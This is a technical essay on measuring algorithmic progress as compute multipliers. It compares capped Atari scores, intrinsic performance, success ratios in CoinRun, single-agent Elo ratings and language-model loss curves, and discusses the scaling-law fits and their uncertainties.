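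SPR's curve of score against compute would also differ for each way of combining the scores, so the four rows could give four different compute multipliers. One way to avoid this is to convert each game's score into compute before averaging, as Hilton, Tang and Schulman do with intrinsic performance.

### What happens near a cap

The same problem affects comparisons between the strongest agents. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* lists these results for all 57 games:

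| | MEME | MEME | Agent57 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames | 200 million | 1 billion | 90 billion | 20 billion |
| Mean | 3,305% | 4,087% | 4,766% | 4,998% |
| Median | 848% | 1,185% | 1,933% | 2,041% |
| Capped mean | 98% | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| 5th percentile | 100% | 119% | 116% | 0% |

MuZero is the best agent by mean and median but the worst by capped mean. Further progress in the games it has already mastered can't raise its capped mean, which depends entirely on the few games where it fails.

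A capped mean becomes harder to raise as an agent approaches the cap, because only the hardest games are still below the human reference. MEME was at 98% after 200 million frames and needed about 190 million more to gain the last 2 points. Once agents exceed the human reference on every game, the capped mean can't distinguish between them. MEME after a billion frames and Agent57 after 90 billion both score 100%, although their medians are far apart.

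Agarwal and colleagues also proposed the optimality gap, the average amount by which scores fall short of a target, usually 100%. With that target, the gap equals 100% minus the capped mean of the same scores, so both measures stop changing at the same point. The gap is useful for showing how far an agent is below the target, but not for comparing two agents that have already reached it.

The interquartile mean has no cap, so it keeps rising as agents improve. However, it can exceed 100% even when an agent fails in up to a quarter of the games. BBF scores above 100% on the 100,000-step benchmark, but Schwarzer and colleagues point out that no agent has beaten the human reference in all 26 games without much more than two hours of play.

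Another option is to raise the cap. In 2019, Marin Toromanoff and colleagues argued for comparing agents with human world records instead of the tester's scores. The median world record is 4,400% on the usual scale. In a game with that record, the tester would score about 2% on the new scale and an agent at 1,185% would score 27%, which leaves much more room for improvement.

"Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models", which introduced DreamerV2, an agent that learns by practising in its own model of a game, divides scores by the world record and caps them at the record. The cap stops a few games with unlimited scores from dominating the mean, while still giving agents credit for progress well beyond the tester's level. But capped scores stop rising at the record, which agents reach in a few games long before the others. An agent can also appear to make little progress in a game where the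 record is extremely high.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still mostly use the two frame budgets. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) trains its agent, Wayfarer, for 200 million frames and reports the mean, median, interquartile mean and optimality gap. Its main results use each run's average score over the last tenth of training. When the paper averages over all of training, Wayfarer's mean improves relative to that of DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2. An average over all of training reflects how quickly an agent learns as well as how well it plays at the end, so the choice of averaging period can change a comparison too.

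For the 100,000-step benchmark, the textbook-style overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still named BBF as the leading agent. It ranks the larger network as BBF's most important change and the extra updates as the second most important. Both increase the compute per frame. *NASDAQ* (2026) reports mean scores of 93% for its own agent, 65% for SPR and 125% for DreamerV3. All three are well below EfficientZero's 194% from 2021, although *Breakout* accounts for much of that difference. SPR's mean was 70% in Ye and colleagues' comparison, so the same agent can have different scores in different papers.

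The clearest recent evidence on compute comes from Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*. They trained five BBF networks together and averaged their estimates of how good each action was, which makes the estimates less noisy. They also trained a single, much wider BBF network with about as many parameters as the five combined. All three agents saw the same number of frames and made two updates per step:

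| Agent | Interquartile mean | GPU time relative to BBF |
|---|---|---|
| BBF | 84% | 1 |
| Five networks (MeanQ-BBF) | 96% | 8.1 |
| One wider network | 72% | 14.0 |

The five-network agent is more sample-efficient than BBF but seems less compute-efficient. According to Schwarzer and colleagues, BBF scores above 100% with eight updates per step. Their running times imply that this takes about four times as much GPU time as two updates per step. If the two papers' results are comparable, BBF can match the five-network agent with at most half the compute, so the newer agent's compute multiplier is below 0.5. Feigenbaum and colleagues expect more updates to improve their agent too, so it could still be the better choice when frames are scarce and compute is plentiful.

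The wider network used 14 times as much compute as BBF but played worse, probably because it overfitted. BBF's score therefore depends on whether extra compute goes into more updates, a larger network or more frames, and a multiplier is fair only if the old agent uses its compute in the best way.

*Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) covers agents that, like DQN and BBF, learn to estimate the value of each action. It fits a curve showing which combinations of data and compute reach a given level of performance, then uses the curve to find the best way to divide a budget between them. Such a curve could help convert a saving in frames into a saving in compute. The paper fits its curves to small training runs and reports that they predict larger ones reliably. However, it doesn't focus on the best balance between network size and the number of updates, and that balance strongly affects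 both BBF's score and the compute it uses.

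## Measuring bounded game scores in units of compute

To convert an Atari-style score into a compute multiplier, we need a curve of the old method's score against compute. A language model's loss falls smoothly as training compute grows, but a raw game score often rises unevenly. The game's designer decides how many points each action earns, and those points need not reflect how hard the action is to learn.

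In *StarPilot*, the shooting game that Hilton, Tang and Schulman studied, scoring the first 5 or 10 points takes most of the skill. An agent's score can therefore rise slowly for a long time and then double quickly, even though the agent isn't learning any faster.

The opposite can also happen, as in a packing puzzle described by Liu and colleagues. A program places 26 circles inside a square, and its score is the sum of their radii. Raising the score from 1 to 2 is trivial, but a program that raised it from 2.634 to 2.635 set a new record.

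### Intrinsic performance

Hilton and colleagues replaced each score with its intrinsic performance, the minimum training compute needed to reach that score with a network of any size in the same family. An invented example shows how to read it off the compute frontier. Suppose we train three networks with the old method and record their average scores as training continues:

| Compute | Small network | Medium network | Large network | Best score |
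|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 8 | 8 | 17 | 16 | 17 |
| 16 | 8 | 19 | 20 | 20 |

A score of 10 has an intrinsic performance of 4, because no network reached it with less compute. A score of 17 has an intrinsic performance of 8, and a score of 20 has 16. The step from 10 to 17 is 7 points and the step from 17 to 20 is 3, but each doubles the intrinsic performance.

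Suppose that a new method scores 17 with 2 units of compute. The old method needs 8 units, so the compute multiplier is 4. In general, if $I$ is the intrinsic performance of the new method's score, measured with the old method's networks, then

$$M = \frac{I}{C}.$$

Here $I$ is the $C'$ in the original definition of the multiplier. Intrinsic performance therefore needs no separate conversion step, unlike an Elo gain.

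Real training runs are too noisy, and researchers can afford too few network sizes, to read the frontier directly from a table. Hilton and colleagues instead fitted all the learning curves together with a power law:

$$\frac{1}{I^{\beta}} = \frac{a}{N^{\alpha_N}} + \frac{b}{E^{\alpha_E}}.$$

$N$ is the number of network parameters, $E$ is the number of interactions (steps of play), and the other symbols are constants. They measured compute as $N \times E$, which is roughly proportional to FLOP. They numerically fitted the constants, together with an increasing function from scores to $I$, to match the curves as closely as possible. The first term on the right shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the agent gains experience. If either network size or experience stays fixed, it eventually limits performance.

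For *StarPilot* in its hard mode, $\alpha_N$ is 0.453 and $\alpha_E$ is 0.533. With ten times the compute, the best network is about 3.5 times as large and plays about 2.9 times as long. If we instead keep a network that was the best size for its original budget and train it ten times as long, the fit predicts only the improvement we would get from 5 times the compute with the best network size. Even unlimited training of that network would match no more than a 12-fold increase in compute. Comparisons that hold the old method's network fixed can therefore inflate the multiplier by a factor of two or more.

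### Where the power law was tested

Hilton and colleagues used three games from the Procgen Benchmark, which generates new levels at random: *StarPilot*, *CoinRun* and *FruitBot*. They trained agents in the easy and hard modes of each game, using networks of twelve widths, with about 19,000 to 40 million parameters, and three runs per width. They also studied a two-player version of the strategy game *Dota 2*, with one run per network size, and a toy task in which the agent identifies handwritten digits.

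The power law fitted all of these environments, but only after Hilton and colleagues excluded the start of training. For the Procgen games they left out the first 1/64 of each run. For the digits they used only the last part, because $\alpha_E$ was lower earlier on. The size of the best network grew as compute to a power between about 0.4 and 0.8. They caution against relying on the exact constants, partly because they didn't do a separate training run for each compute budget.

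Intrinsic performance equals compute on the frontier by definition, so a good fit there proves little. The evidence is that one formula with two exponents also fit networks that were too small or too large for their compute budgets.

A *Dota 2* network needed about 2,000 times as much training as a digit network of the same size to be compute-efficient. Their compute multipliers can still be comparable despite this difference, because each multiplier is a ratio between two amounts of compute in the same game. In the digit task, Hilton and colleagues also varied how far ahead the agent had to consider rewards. Looking further ahead mostly increased the training needed and had little effect on how the best network size grew with compute.

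Intrinsic performance can predict how an untested network would do, but only for scores that some network has already reached. For example, the fit predicts that an infinitely wide *StarPilot* network would match the largest real one after about half as many interactions. It can't predict the score from using more compute than the measured range covers. For hard *StarPilot*, that range runs from about $10^{14}$ to $2 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP. If a new method scored above the top of the range, we would know only that the old method needs more than $2 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP to match it.

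### Success rates in CoinRun

Predicting unseen scores requires a performance measure that has a simple relationship with compute. Hilton and colleagues found one for *CoinRun*, where an agent gets 10 points if it collects a coin at the end of the level and 0 if it doesn't. They divided the number of failures by the number of successes. This ratio, $F$, fell as compute to the power 0.40 in easy mode and 0.48 in hard mode. (Those are the values in the main text. The appendix has them the other way round.)

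With the exponent of 0.40, the compute multiplier for an improvement in the success rate is

$$M = \left(\frac{F_{\text{old}}}{F_{\text{new}}}\right)^{1/0.40}.$$

An agent that succeeds 70% of the time has an $F$ of 30/70, or 0.43. At 75%, $F$ is 25/75, or 0.33. The ratio of the two is 1.29, and raising it to the power 2.5 gives a multiplier of 1.9. The same 5-point gain is worth far more close to 100%:

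| Success rate | Fall in $F$ | Multiplier with exponent 0.40 | Multiplier with exponent 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% to 75% | 1.3-fold | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% to 85% | 1.4-fold | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 94% to 99% | 6.3-fold | 100 | 47 |

The exponent matters most in the last row, where it changes the multiplier by a factor of two. The appendix's constants imply that the data reached a success rate of about 99.4% in easy mode but about 97% in hard mode, so the 99% in that row would be an extrapolation if the exponent is for hard mode.

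The *CoinRun* result has the same form as the power law for board games if we treat each level as an opponent and an agent's odds of success as its playing strength relative to the level. With an exponent of 0.40, ten times the compute then adds 160 Elo points. Raising the success rate from 70% to 75% adds 44 points, and raising it from 94% to 99% adds 320.

We can therefore calculate a compute multiplier in *CoinRun* even though the success rate is capped at 100%, provided that we can measure rare failures accurately. Fogelson and colleagues make a similar point about benchmarks scored from 0 to 100. If the error rate falls as a power of compute, its logarithm keeps falling steadily even when the score barely moves. They call this counting the "nines" of reliability, as in 99% and 99.9%.

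However, measuring a low failure rate precisely takes many test levels. At a success rate of 99%, a test of 1,000 levels should contain about 10 failures, give or take 3. With an exponent of 0.40, an error of 3 failures changes the multiplier by a factor of about two. The power law also may not continue. Some levels might be impossible for a network that can't see or remember enough, and the failure rate would then stop falling however much compute we added.

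### The highest ratings in Dota 2

*Dota 2* already has a rating system. Hilton and colleagues used TrueSkill, which resembles Elo in that rating differences predict the chance of winning. Over most of the range, the rating rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. In their fit, each additional TrueSkill point corresponds to multiplying compute by about 1.55.

At high ratings, the agents fell below the line. Hilton and colleagues conjectured that this family of networks has a maximum attainable rating, similar to the irreducible loss of a language model. They tried two curves with such a maximum but couldn't tell which made more sense, because they had little data near the top. The maximum was 54.0 for one curve and 35.4 for the other.

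To see how much this matters, we can calculate the compute needed to raise an agent's rating from 25, roughly where the data end, to 30:

| Assumed curve | Maximum rating | Compute multiplier from 25 to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | None | 9 |
| First curve with a maximum | 54.0 | 50 |
| Second curve with a maximum | 35.4 | 250 |

The straight line easily allows a rating of 36, but the last curve rules it out. All three curves describe much of the measured range, but the *Dota 2* data can't support a compute multiplier for either rating.

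If there is a maximum score, it depends on the training method and the family of networks, so a better method could have a higher one. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that different training methods level off at different performance ceilings in language models trained with reinforcement learning. A new method that passed the old method's ceiling would have no finite compute multiplier over the old method, as with KataGo and the older Go programs.

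### Elo ratings for single-player games

*StarPilot* has no opponent, so it has no natural Elo rating. Zheng, Lyle, Khetarpal and Dabney of Google DeepMind created one in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*. They set aside 1,024 levels and had every trained agent play all of them. For each pair of agents, the one with the higher return, or total reward, won the level, and equal returns counted as half a win each. They then fitted Elo ratings to the win rates and set the rating of random play to zero.

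Zheng and colleagues did this for *StarPilot* and for *Craftax*, a survival game that rewards achievements such as defeating enemies and entering a dungeon. All the agents learned with A2C, a standard algorithm that trains one part of the network to choose actions and another to predict future reward. At each of several compute budgets, they trained networks of different sizes, with ten runs per size. For each budget, they fitted a curve to rating against network size and took its peak as the best rating.

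With budgets from $10^{15}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP, the best rating in *StarPilot* rose by 241 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best rating in *Craftax* rose by 224. These slopes are close to the 220 points found in Connect Four and Pentago, though the ratings come from such different contests that the agreement may mean nothing. A 100-point gain corresponds to a compute multiplier of 2.6 in *StarPilot* and 2.8 in *Craftax*.

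Unlike most studies of this kind, this one tested its predictions at larger budgets. The last column of the table converts each error into compute, using the fitted slope for that game:

| Game | Compute in FLOP | Predicted rating | Actual rating | Error as a factor of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *StarPilot* | $10^{18}$ | 1,152 | 1,111 | 1.5 |
| *Craftax* | $10^{18}$ | 2,043 | 2,088 | 1.6 |
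| *StarPilot* | $10^{19}$ | 1,392 | 1,312 | 2.2 |
| *Craftax* | $10^{19}$ | 2,267 | 2,186 | 2.3 |

At $10^{18}$ FLOP, the line was too high for one game and too low for the other. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, it was about 80 points too high for both. According to the line, an agent needs about $4.6 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP to reach a rating of 1,312 in *StarPilot*, but the real agents used 2.2 times as much.

A factor of about two is a good result for a prediction that goes 100 times beyond the fitted budgets, but it may understate the shortfall in *Craftax*. Among runs with the predicted network size, the last tenfold increase in compute added 210 points in *StarPilot* and 123 in *Craftax*, the latter about half the fitted slope. At these lower rates, the agents would need another 2.4 times the compute to reach the predicted rating in *StarPilot* and another 4.5 times in *Craftax*.

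Zheng and colleagues could train only one network size at $10^{19}$ FLOP, so part of the shortfall may come from choosing the wrong size. At $10^{18}$, the predicted size scored only 8 points below the best size they tried in *StarPilot* and 25 points below it in *Craftax*. A flattening curve therefore plausibly explains at least some of the shortfall, but results at one larger budget aren't enough to establish this.

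They also fitted straight lines to the mean return. In *StarPilot*, the line fit the returns at smaller budgets but extrapolated badly. In *Craftax*, it didn't fit even the returns at smaller budgets. Elo was clearly easier to predict with a straight line, although another curve might have worked better for mean return.

The largest *Craftax* agents reached 54.0% on the game's standard scale, compared with a previous best of 20.6%. But they trained on 135 billion frames, while the earlier agent used 4 billion. As with Double DQN, these final scores aren't enough to calculate a compute multiplier.

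### What single-agent Elo changes

Intrinsic performance only relabels the scores, so it can't change which of two agents ranks higher. Single-agent Elo can change the ranking because it ignores the size of each win. Suppose one agent scores 12 on nine levels and 2 on the tenth, while another scores 10 on nine levels and 20 on the tenth. Both average 11 points, but the first wins 90% of the levels and so leads by 382 Elo points. The old method may therefore need one amount of compute to match a new agent's mean return and a different amount to match its Elo.

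Ignoring the size of a win helps when a few levels have huge scores, but hurts when the points themselves matter. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings have no direct meaning in the task, so the ratings may be less useful where rewards measure something important.

Ties create another problem. In a pass-or-fail game such as *CoinRun*, two agents tie whenever both succeed or both fail. If their success rates are $p$ and $q$, the first agent's win rate against the second is

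$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{p-q}{2}.$$

The Elo gap from a direct comparison between two agents depends only on the difference between their success rates. Agents at 70% and 75% are 17 Elo points apart, and so are agents at 94% and 99%. But the first improvement is equivalent to 1.9 times the compute, and the second to about 100 times. Single-agent Elo loses this information, while the failure-to-success ratio keeps it. Similar ties will occur in any game with a score cap once most agents reach the cap.

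Chess testers face the same difficulty when strong engines draw nearly every game. They can choose unbalanced openings, and a designer of single-player tests could likewise choose harder levels. Both the old and new methods would have to play the harder levels, and the multiplier might change if the new method had a greater advantage on them.

Luck also affects the ratings. An agent that averages 5 points more than another wins only about 57% of the levels if each agent's scores vary independently across levels with a standard deviation of about 20 points. If the standard deviation is 1 point, it wins nearly all of them. The same gain in skill can therefore give a small Elo lead in one game and a large one in another. A multiplier avoids this problem if its slope and rating gap come from the same game and levels.

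The ratings also depend on which other agents are in the league, because Zheng and colleagues fit one number per agent to all the win rates at once. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) describes Nash averaging, a method that avoids one form of this dependence. It weights agents and tasks by solving a game built from the results, and adding a copy of an agent or task doesn't change the outcome. However, nobody has shown that these ratings increase linearly with compute.

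Lastly, the straight lines come from one algorithm in two games, and *Craftax* has an exception. A larger network beat a smaller one at $10^{14}$ FLOP, fell behind it at $3 \times 10^{14}$, and led again at $10^{15}$. Zheng and colleagues think this happens because agents first learn to fight, then stop fighting while they learn to enter the dungeon, which gives more reward. During this switch, the network can reuse the capacity it no longer needs for fighting, so a small network does well, and it also sees more frames for the same compute.

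The individual achievement records support this explanation. Success at entering the dungeon rose between $10^{14}$ and $3 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP, as the agents learned to avoid battles. Zheng and colleagues left the $10^{14}$ results out of their *Craftax* fits for this reason. They argue that not every game will have a scaling law. A multiplier from this part of the curve could change quickly with the budget, and a comparison that tested only one network size could be badly wrong.

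### Could either method work for Atari?

Both methods would in principle work for Atari games, but published Atari results usually cover a single network size and often give only a final score or a curve of score against frames.

To measure intrinsic performance, a researcher would choose an old method such as DQN, train networks of many sizes on each game, and record the score and the FLOP used throughout training. Copying the Procgen design, with twelve sizes and three runs per size, would take 2,052 training runs for all 57 games. The researcher could then use the old method's frontier to find the compute it needs to match each new agent's score, and divide that by the new agent's compute. A smaller sample of games would be enough for a first estimate.

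Comparing the methods game by game would give one multiplier per game and avoid averaging scores with very different scales. In some games, such as those where the old method hardly learns, it would never match the new one, so we would have only a lower bound on the multiplier. The median multiplier would still have a definite value if the old method caught up in more than half of the games, but the average would not.

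For DQN and its successors, compute per frame also depends on how often they update the network. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* shows that the ratio of updates to data controls the trade-off between data and compute for these methods. A fair frontier would therefore have to include several update rates, which would multiply the number of runs again.

We also have to decide how to count the compute used to run the game. Hilton and colleagues include it by making total compute proportional to $(N + N_e)E$, where $N$ is the size of the agent's network, $E$ is the number of interactions with the game, and $N_e$ is the size of a network that would use as much compute per step as the game does. If $N_e$ is very large, the total depends almost entirely on the number of interactions, as in the usual Atari comparisons of sample efficiency. If $N_e$ is close to zero, only the network's compute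 matters. The multiplier between the same two agents can therefore change with $N_e$.

Single-agent Elo could use existing results more easily. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes a voting method in which the ranking of agents by average score in each of the 57 games counts as a vote. We could similarly treat each game as a contest between agents. An agent that scored higher than another in 40 of the 57 games would lead by 149 Elo points, and a huge score in *Breakout* would count as only one win.

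The choice of rating method would still matter, because an old agent could match a new one under one method and remain far behind under another. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) combines Atari results from many papers and finds that the human reference ranks above only DQN and random play when every game has equal weight. Its own method concentrates on games that are hard but solvable, where the human reference does relatively well. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* finds the human reference tied with the best agents under Nash averaging.

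Ranking the agents doesn't provide the missing compute data either. To convert a 149-point lead into a multiplier, we would need to train versions of the old agent with different compute budgets and rate them in the same league. To rate agents within one game, we would also need individual episode scores, since an average doesn't show how often one agent beats another. Atari games have no randomly generated levels, but researchers could compare episodes with different random action repeats.

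*Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* varied network size and the amount of data in several Atari games, but its agents learned by copying an expert. We therefore can't use its curves to estimate how much compute DQN would need to reach the same scores by learning from its own play.

Any new sweep would also have to tune the old method at each budget. In *StarPilot*, Zheng and colleagues found that the best batch size, the amount of data in each update, grew about 2.5-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. To find such trends, they tried 196 combinations of network size, batch size and learning rate at each of seven budgets. If an Atari researcher kept DQN's original settings at every budget, DQN would probably need more compute to match a new agent than a tuned DQN would, and the new agent's multiplier would be too high.

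## Comparison with multipliers derived from language-model loss

Language-model researchers have much of the data that published Atari results leave out. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) collects test results for more than 400 models, about 60% of them with the size of the network and the amount of training text. These two numbers are enough to estimate training compute, at roughly 6 FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text.

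Loss, the usual performance measure for language models, also suits the conversion. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* notes that this measure, unlike game rewards, has a clear basis in information theory.

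### From loss to a multiplier

To find how much compute the old method would need, researchers train it at several budgets and fit a curve such as

$$L(C) = L_\infty + \frac{k}{C^{\alpha}}.$$

Here $L_\infty$ is the irreducible loss. Text is never fully predictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss. The second term is the reducible loss, which shrinks as a power of compute. If the two methods train with the same compute and end with losses $L_{\text{old}}$ and $L_{\text{new}}$, the compute multiplier is

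$$M = \left(\frac{L_{\text{old}} - L_\infty}{L_{\text{new}} - L_\infty}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

With an exponent of 0.15, doubling the compute removes about 10% of the reducible loss. A new method that cuts the reducible loss from 0.50 to 0.45 has a multiplier of 2.0. If it cuts the reducible loss from 0.20 to 0.15, the multiplier is 6.8, although the loss falls by 0.05 in both cases. Loss has a limit, as a game score often does, and equal gains require more compute near it. The formula has the same form as the one for *CoinRun*, with reducible loss in place of the ratio of failures to successes.

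The exponent has a large effect on the multiplier. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports an exponent of 0.093 from its own experiments and notes that an influential 2022 study found 0.154 with a different tokenizer and dataset.

| Fall in reducible loss | Multiplier with exponent 0.093 | Multiplier with exponent 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.45 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 0.20 to 0.15 | 22 | 6.8 |

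The other uncertain number is the limit itself. A game's rules usually fix its maximum score, but nobody knows exactly how predictable a collection of text is, so researchers estimate the irreducible loss as part of the fit. Suppose that the old model has a total loss of 2.10 and the new one 2.05. With an exponent of 0.15, small changes in the assumed limit give quite different answers:

| Assumed irreducible loss | Reducible loss, old and new | Multiplier |
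|---|---|---|
| 1.85 | 0.25 and 0.20 | 4.4 |
| 1.90 | 0.20 and 0.15 | 6.8 |
| 1.95 | 0.15 and 0.10 | 15 |

The multiplier is too large if the assumed limit is too high, and too small if the limit is too low. In a real fit, the exponent would change along with the limit, which offsets part of the error. As an extreme case, suppose the true limit is 1.90 but we fit a plain power law with no limit, matching the right slope at a loss of 2.10. The exponent drops to 0.014, and the multiplier for the fall from 2.10 to 2.05 is 5.4, not far from 6.8. For a fall from 2.40 to 2.35, however, the same power law gives 4.4 instead of the correct 2.0. Like a borrowed Elo slope, a wrong limit gives tolerable results near the data that determined the slope and worse results further away.

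### Published estimates

Ho and colleagues used results on three standard collections of text, from models published between 2012 and 2023. Their starting point was a scaling law with separate terms for network size $N$ and training data $D$:

$$L = L_\infty + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

They replaced $N$ and $D$ with "effective" values that grow by a constant percentage per publication year. A 2020 model thus behaves like a larger 2015 model trained on more data. Since compute is proportional to $N \times D$, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the two growth rates.

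In Ho and colleagues' preferred fit, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That fit sets the irreducible loss to zero because their data were too noisy to estimate it well. When they included it, the halving time was 8.8 months, with an interval of 4.2 to 18.7 months. Leaving it out seems to matter little for the average rate, which they wanted to estimate, but would matter more for a multiplier at one particular loss. Their NeurIPS paper gives a wider 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, equivalent to a 1.5- to 64-fold reduction in the compute needed each year.

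Extrapolating their trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total multiplier of about 22,000. They warn that no multiplier close to this size appears directly in their dataset, and that the calculation doesn't account for some innovations helping only at large scales.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* examines this problem by training small models with and without individual innovations. The separate gains multiply to 21.7-fold, but all the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold gain, so multipliers measured one at a time can't simply be multiplied. The paper then extrapolates to 2023 compute budgets and estimates gains of 352-fold from the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers, 3.7-fold from a better balance between network size and data, and about 2.6-fold from everything else it counts, or about 3,360-fold in total. At $10^{16}$ FLOP, the same innovations might give only a 20-fold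 gain.

The paper compares the totals of 3,360 and 22,000, a factor of 6.5 apart, as if both covered 2012 to 2023. The 22,000 total starts in 2014, the year of the earliest model for which Ho and colleagues knew the training compute. The yearly multipliers are 2.1 and 2.8, a difference that would grow to a factor of about 27 over eleven years. The larger extrapolated gains also depend on LSTM experiments with at most 20.5 million parameters, and the paper acknowledges that its multipliers could be sensitive to the LSTM exponent.

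A third approach is much closer to the way chess programmers use Elo. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* doesn't use loss at all. It combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks by giving each model $m$ a capability $\theta_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $d_b$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda_b(\theta_m - d_b)}}.$$

This has the same form as the Elo formula, with the benchmark as the opponent and $\lambda_b$ setting how sharply scores rise with capability. To get a multiplier, the paper divides the yearly gain in capability at fixed compute by the slope of capability against log compute, as in the chess formula $2^{D/s}$. Within families of Llama models that share a training method, capability rose by 0.168 for each 2.7-fold increase in compute, or 0.116 per doubling. Better algorithms added 0.297 a year at the frontier of capability, which is equivalent to about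 2.6 doublings of compute, or a multiplier of about 6 per year.

The slope is the main source of uncertainty, as it is in chess. Llama 2's slope gives an improvement of 4 times a year and Llama 3.1's gives 20, and the paper can't explain why Llama 3.1 gained so little from extra compute. The full range across the three families is 1 to 50 times a year. The central estimate rises to 9 times a year when based on the models with the best algorithms for their date instead of the most capable ones.

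| Estimate | Performance measure | Compute multiplier per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, preferred fit | Loss, limit set to zero | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, alternative fit | Loss, limit estimated | 2.6 | 1.6 to 7.2 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Loss, extrapolated from small models | 2.1 | Depends on the exponents |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, most capable models | Combined benchmark scores | 6 | 1 to 50 |
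| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, best algorithms | Combined benchmark scores | 9 | 3 to 40 |

The estimates from historical models have the same problem as the regression of chess ratings on computing power. Newer language models had both better algorithms and more compute, so a fit can easily attribute gains from one to the other. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an argument by Whitfill that correcting for this could reduce the estimate of Ho and colleagues by about a factor of ten.

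Agreement between estimates can also tell us little. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, lists three estimates, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. The first is the loss-based figure from Ho and colleagues. The second is a guess of a roughly fourfold improvement a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The third is based on the fall in prices for open models, after removing the part due to cheaper hardware. These estimates measure different quantities, so their similarity could easily be a coincidence.

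### Diminishing returns

Chess Elo and raw language-model loss both improve less with each doubling of compute, so diminishing returns don't distinguish chess multipliers from those derived from loss. With an exponent of 0.15, a doubling lowers the reducible loss by 0.049 when it starts at 0.50 and by 0.020 when it starts at 0.20.

Language-model researchers allow for this by fitting a curve. If they instead used a constant slope, as people do with 70 Elo per doubling, and took it from the higher loss, they would convert the fall from 0.20 to 0.15 into a multiplier of 2.0 instead of 6.8. In chess, too, a slope from a range with less compute is too steep and makes the multiplier too small, while a slope from a range with more compute makes it too large. Matching the two methods directly avoids this bias in both fields.

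### Draws

Draws bias the conversion when the rating gap and the slope come from different kinds of games. The multiplier is too small if the gap comes from balanced openings and the slope from unbalanced ones, and too large if the sources are reversed. Draws cancel out in a match between equally strong sides, though the openings may still have an effect.

Loss measures differences between models more precisely than game results do. If one model gives the correct next token a probability of 50% and another gives it 60%, both would guess the same token, so a test that counted only correct guesses would record a tie. But the loss on that token is 0.69 for the first model and 0.51 for the second. If two chess engines draw every game, their results don't show which one is stronger.

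Benchmarks with right and wrong answers produce ties when two models both solve nearly all the questions or almost none. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* deals with this by combining tests of different difficulty, much as chess testers choose harder openings. The newest benchmarks are still a problem because few models score well on them, and according to the paper, its fit may overestimate their difficulty.

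### Score caps

A cap has no effect on a multiplier if both agents score below it and the tester matches their scores in a single game. If only the new agent reaches the cap, the multiplier is a lower bound, because the new agent might be better than its capped score indicates. If both agents reach the cap, the tester has to reduce their compute before using their scores to calculate a multiplier.

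Caps cause a different error when someone converts points at a constant rate. A rate from the middle of the scale makes gains near the top look far too small, as the *CoinRun* success rates showed. The multiplier from an average of capped scores can be too low, because the average leaves out improvement above the cap, or too high, because the remaining improvement comes from the hardest games, where the old agent may need enormous amounts of compute.

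Irreducible loss is a property of the text, so in principle it is the same for every method tested on that text, whereas a cap can differ between methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* subtracts the same irreducible loss, 1.9, for LSTMs and Transformers. Under that assumption, an LSTM with enough compute can match any Transformer, so the multiplier is always finite. Game researchers can't assume that all methods share a limit, since older Go programs levelled off far below KataGo and a *Dota 2* network may have its own maximum rating.

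The assumption could also fail for text. If LSTMs stop improving at a loss above 1.9, for instance because they use distant words poorly, the fitted curve would underestimate the compute they need. Experiments with small models might not reveal such a plateau. A finite multiplier from a loss curve therefore results partly from the formula, especially when the curve extends far beyond the data.

### Pass rates in reinforcement learning

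Method-specific ceilings are now a direct problem for language models. After training a model to predict text, researchers often train it by reinforcement learning on math or coding problems and measure its pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. The pass rate can't exceed 100%, and it may level off well below that.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* describes experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Khatri, Madaan and their coauthors fitted the pass rate $R$ on math problems that they had kept out of training with an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

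$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_0$ is the starting pass rate and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and $B$ sets the steepness. Rearranging gives

$$\frac{R - R_0}{A - R} = \left(\frac{C}{C_{\text{mid}}}\right)^B.$$

The left side is the gain so far divided by the gain still available, and it grows as a power of compute. If $R_0$ is 0 and $A$ is 1, it becomes the ratio of successes to failures, which is the reciprocal of the ratio in the *CoinRun* law. The longer formula has the advantage of distinguishing a method that learns faster from one that can eventually learn more.

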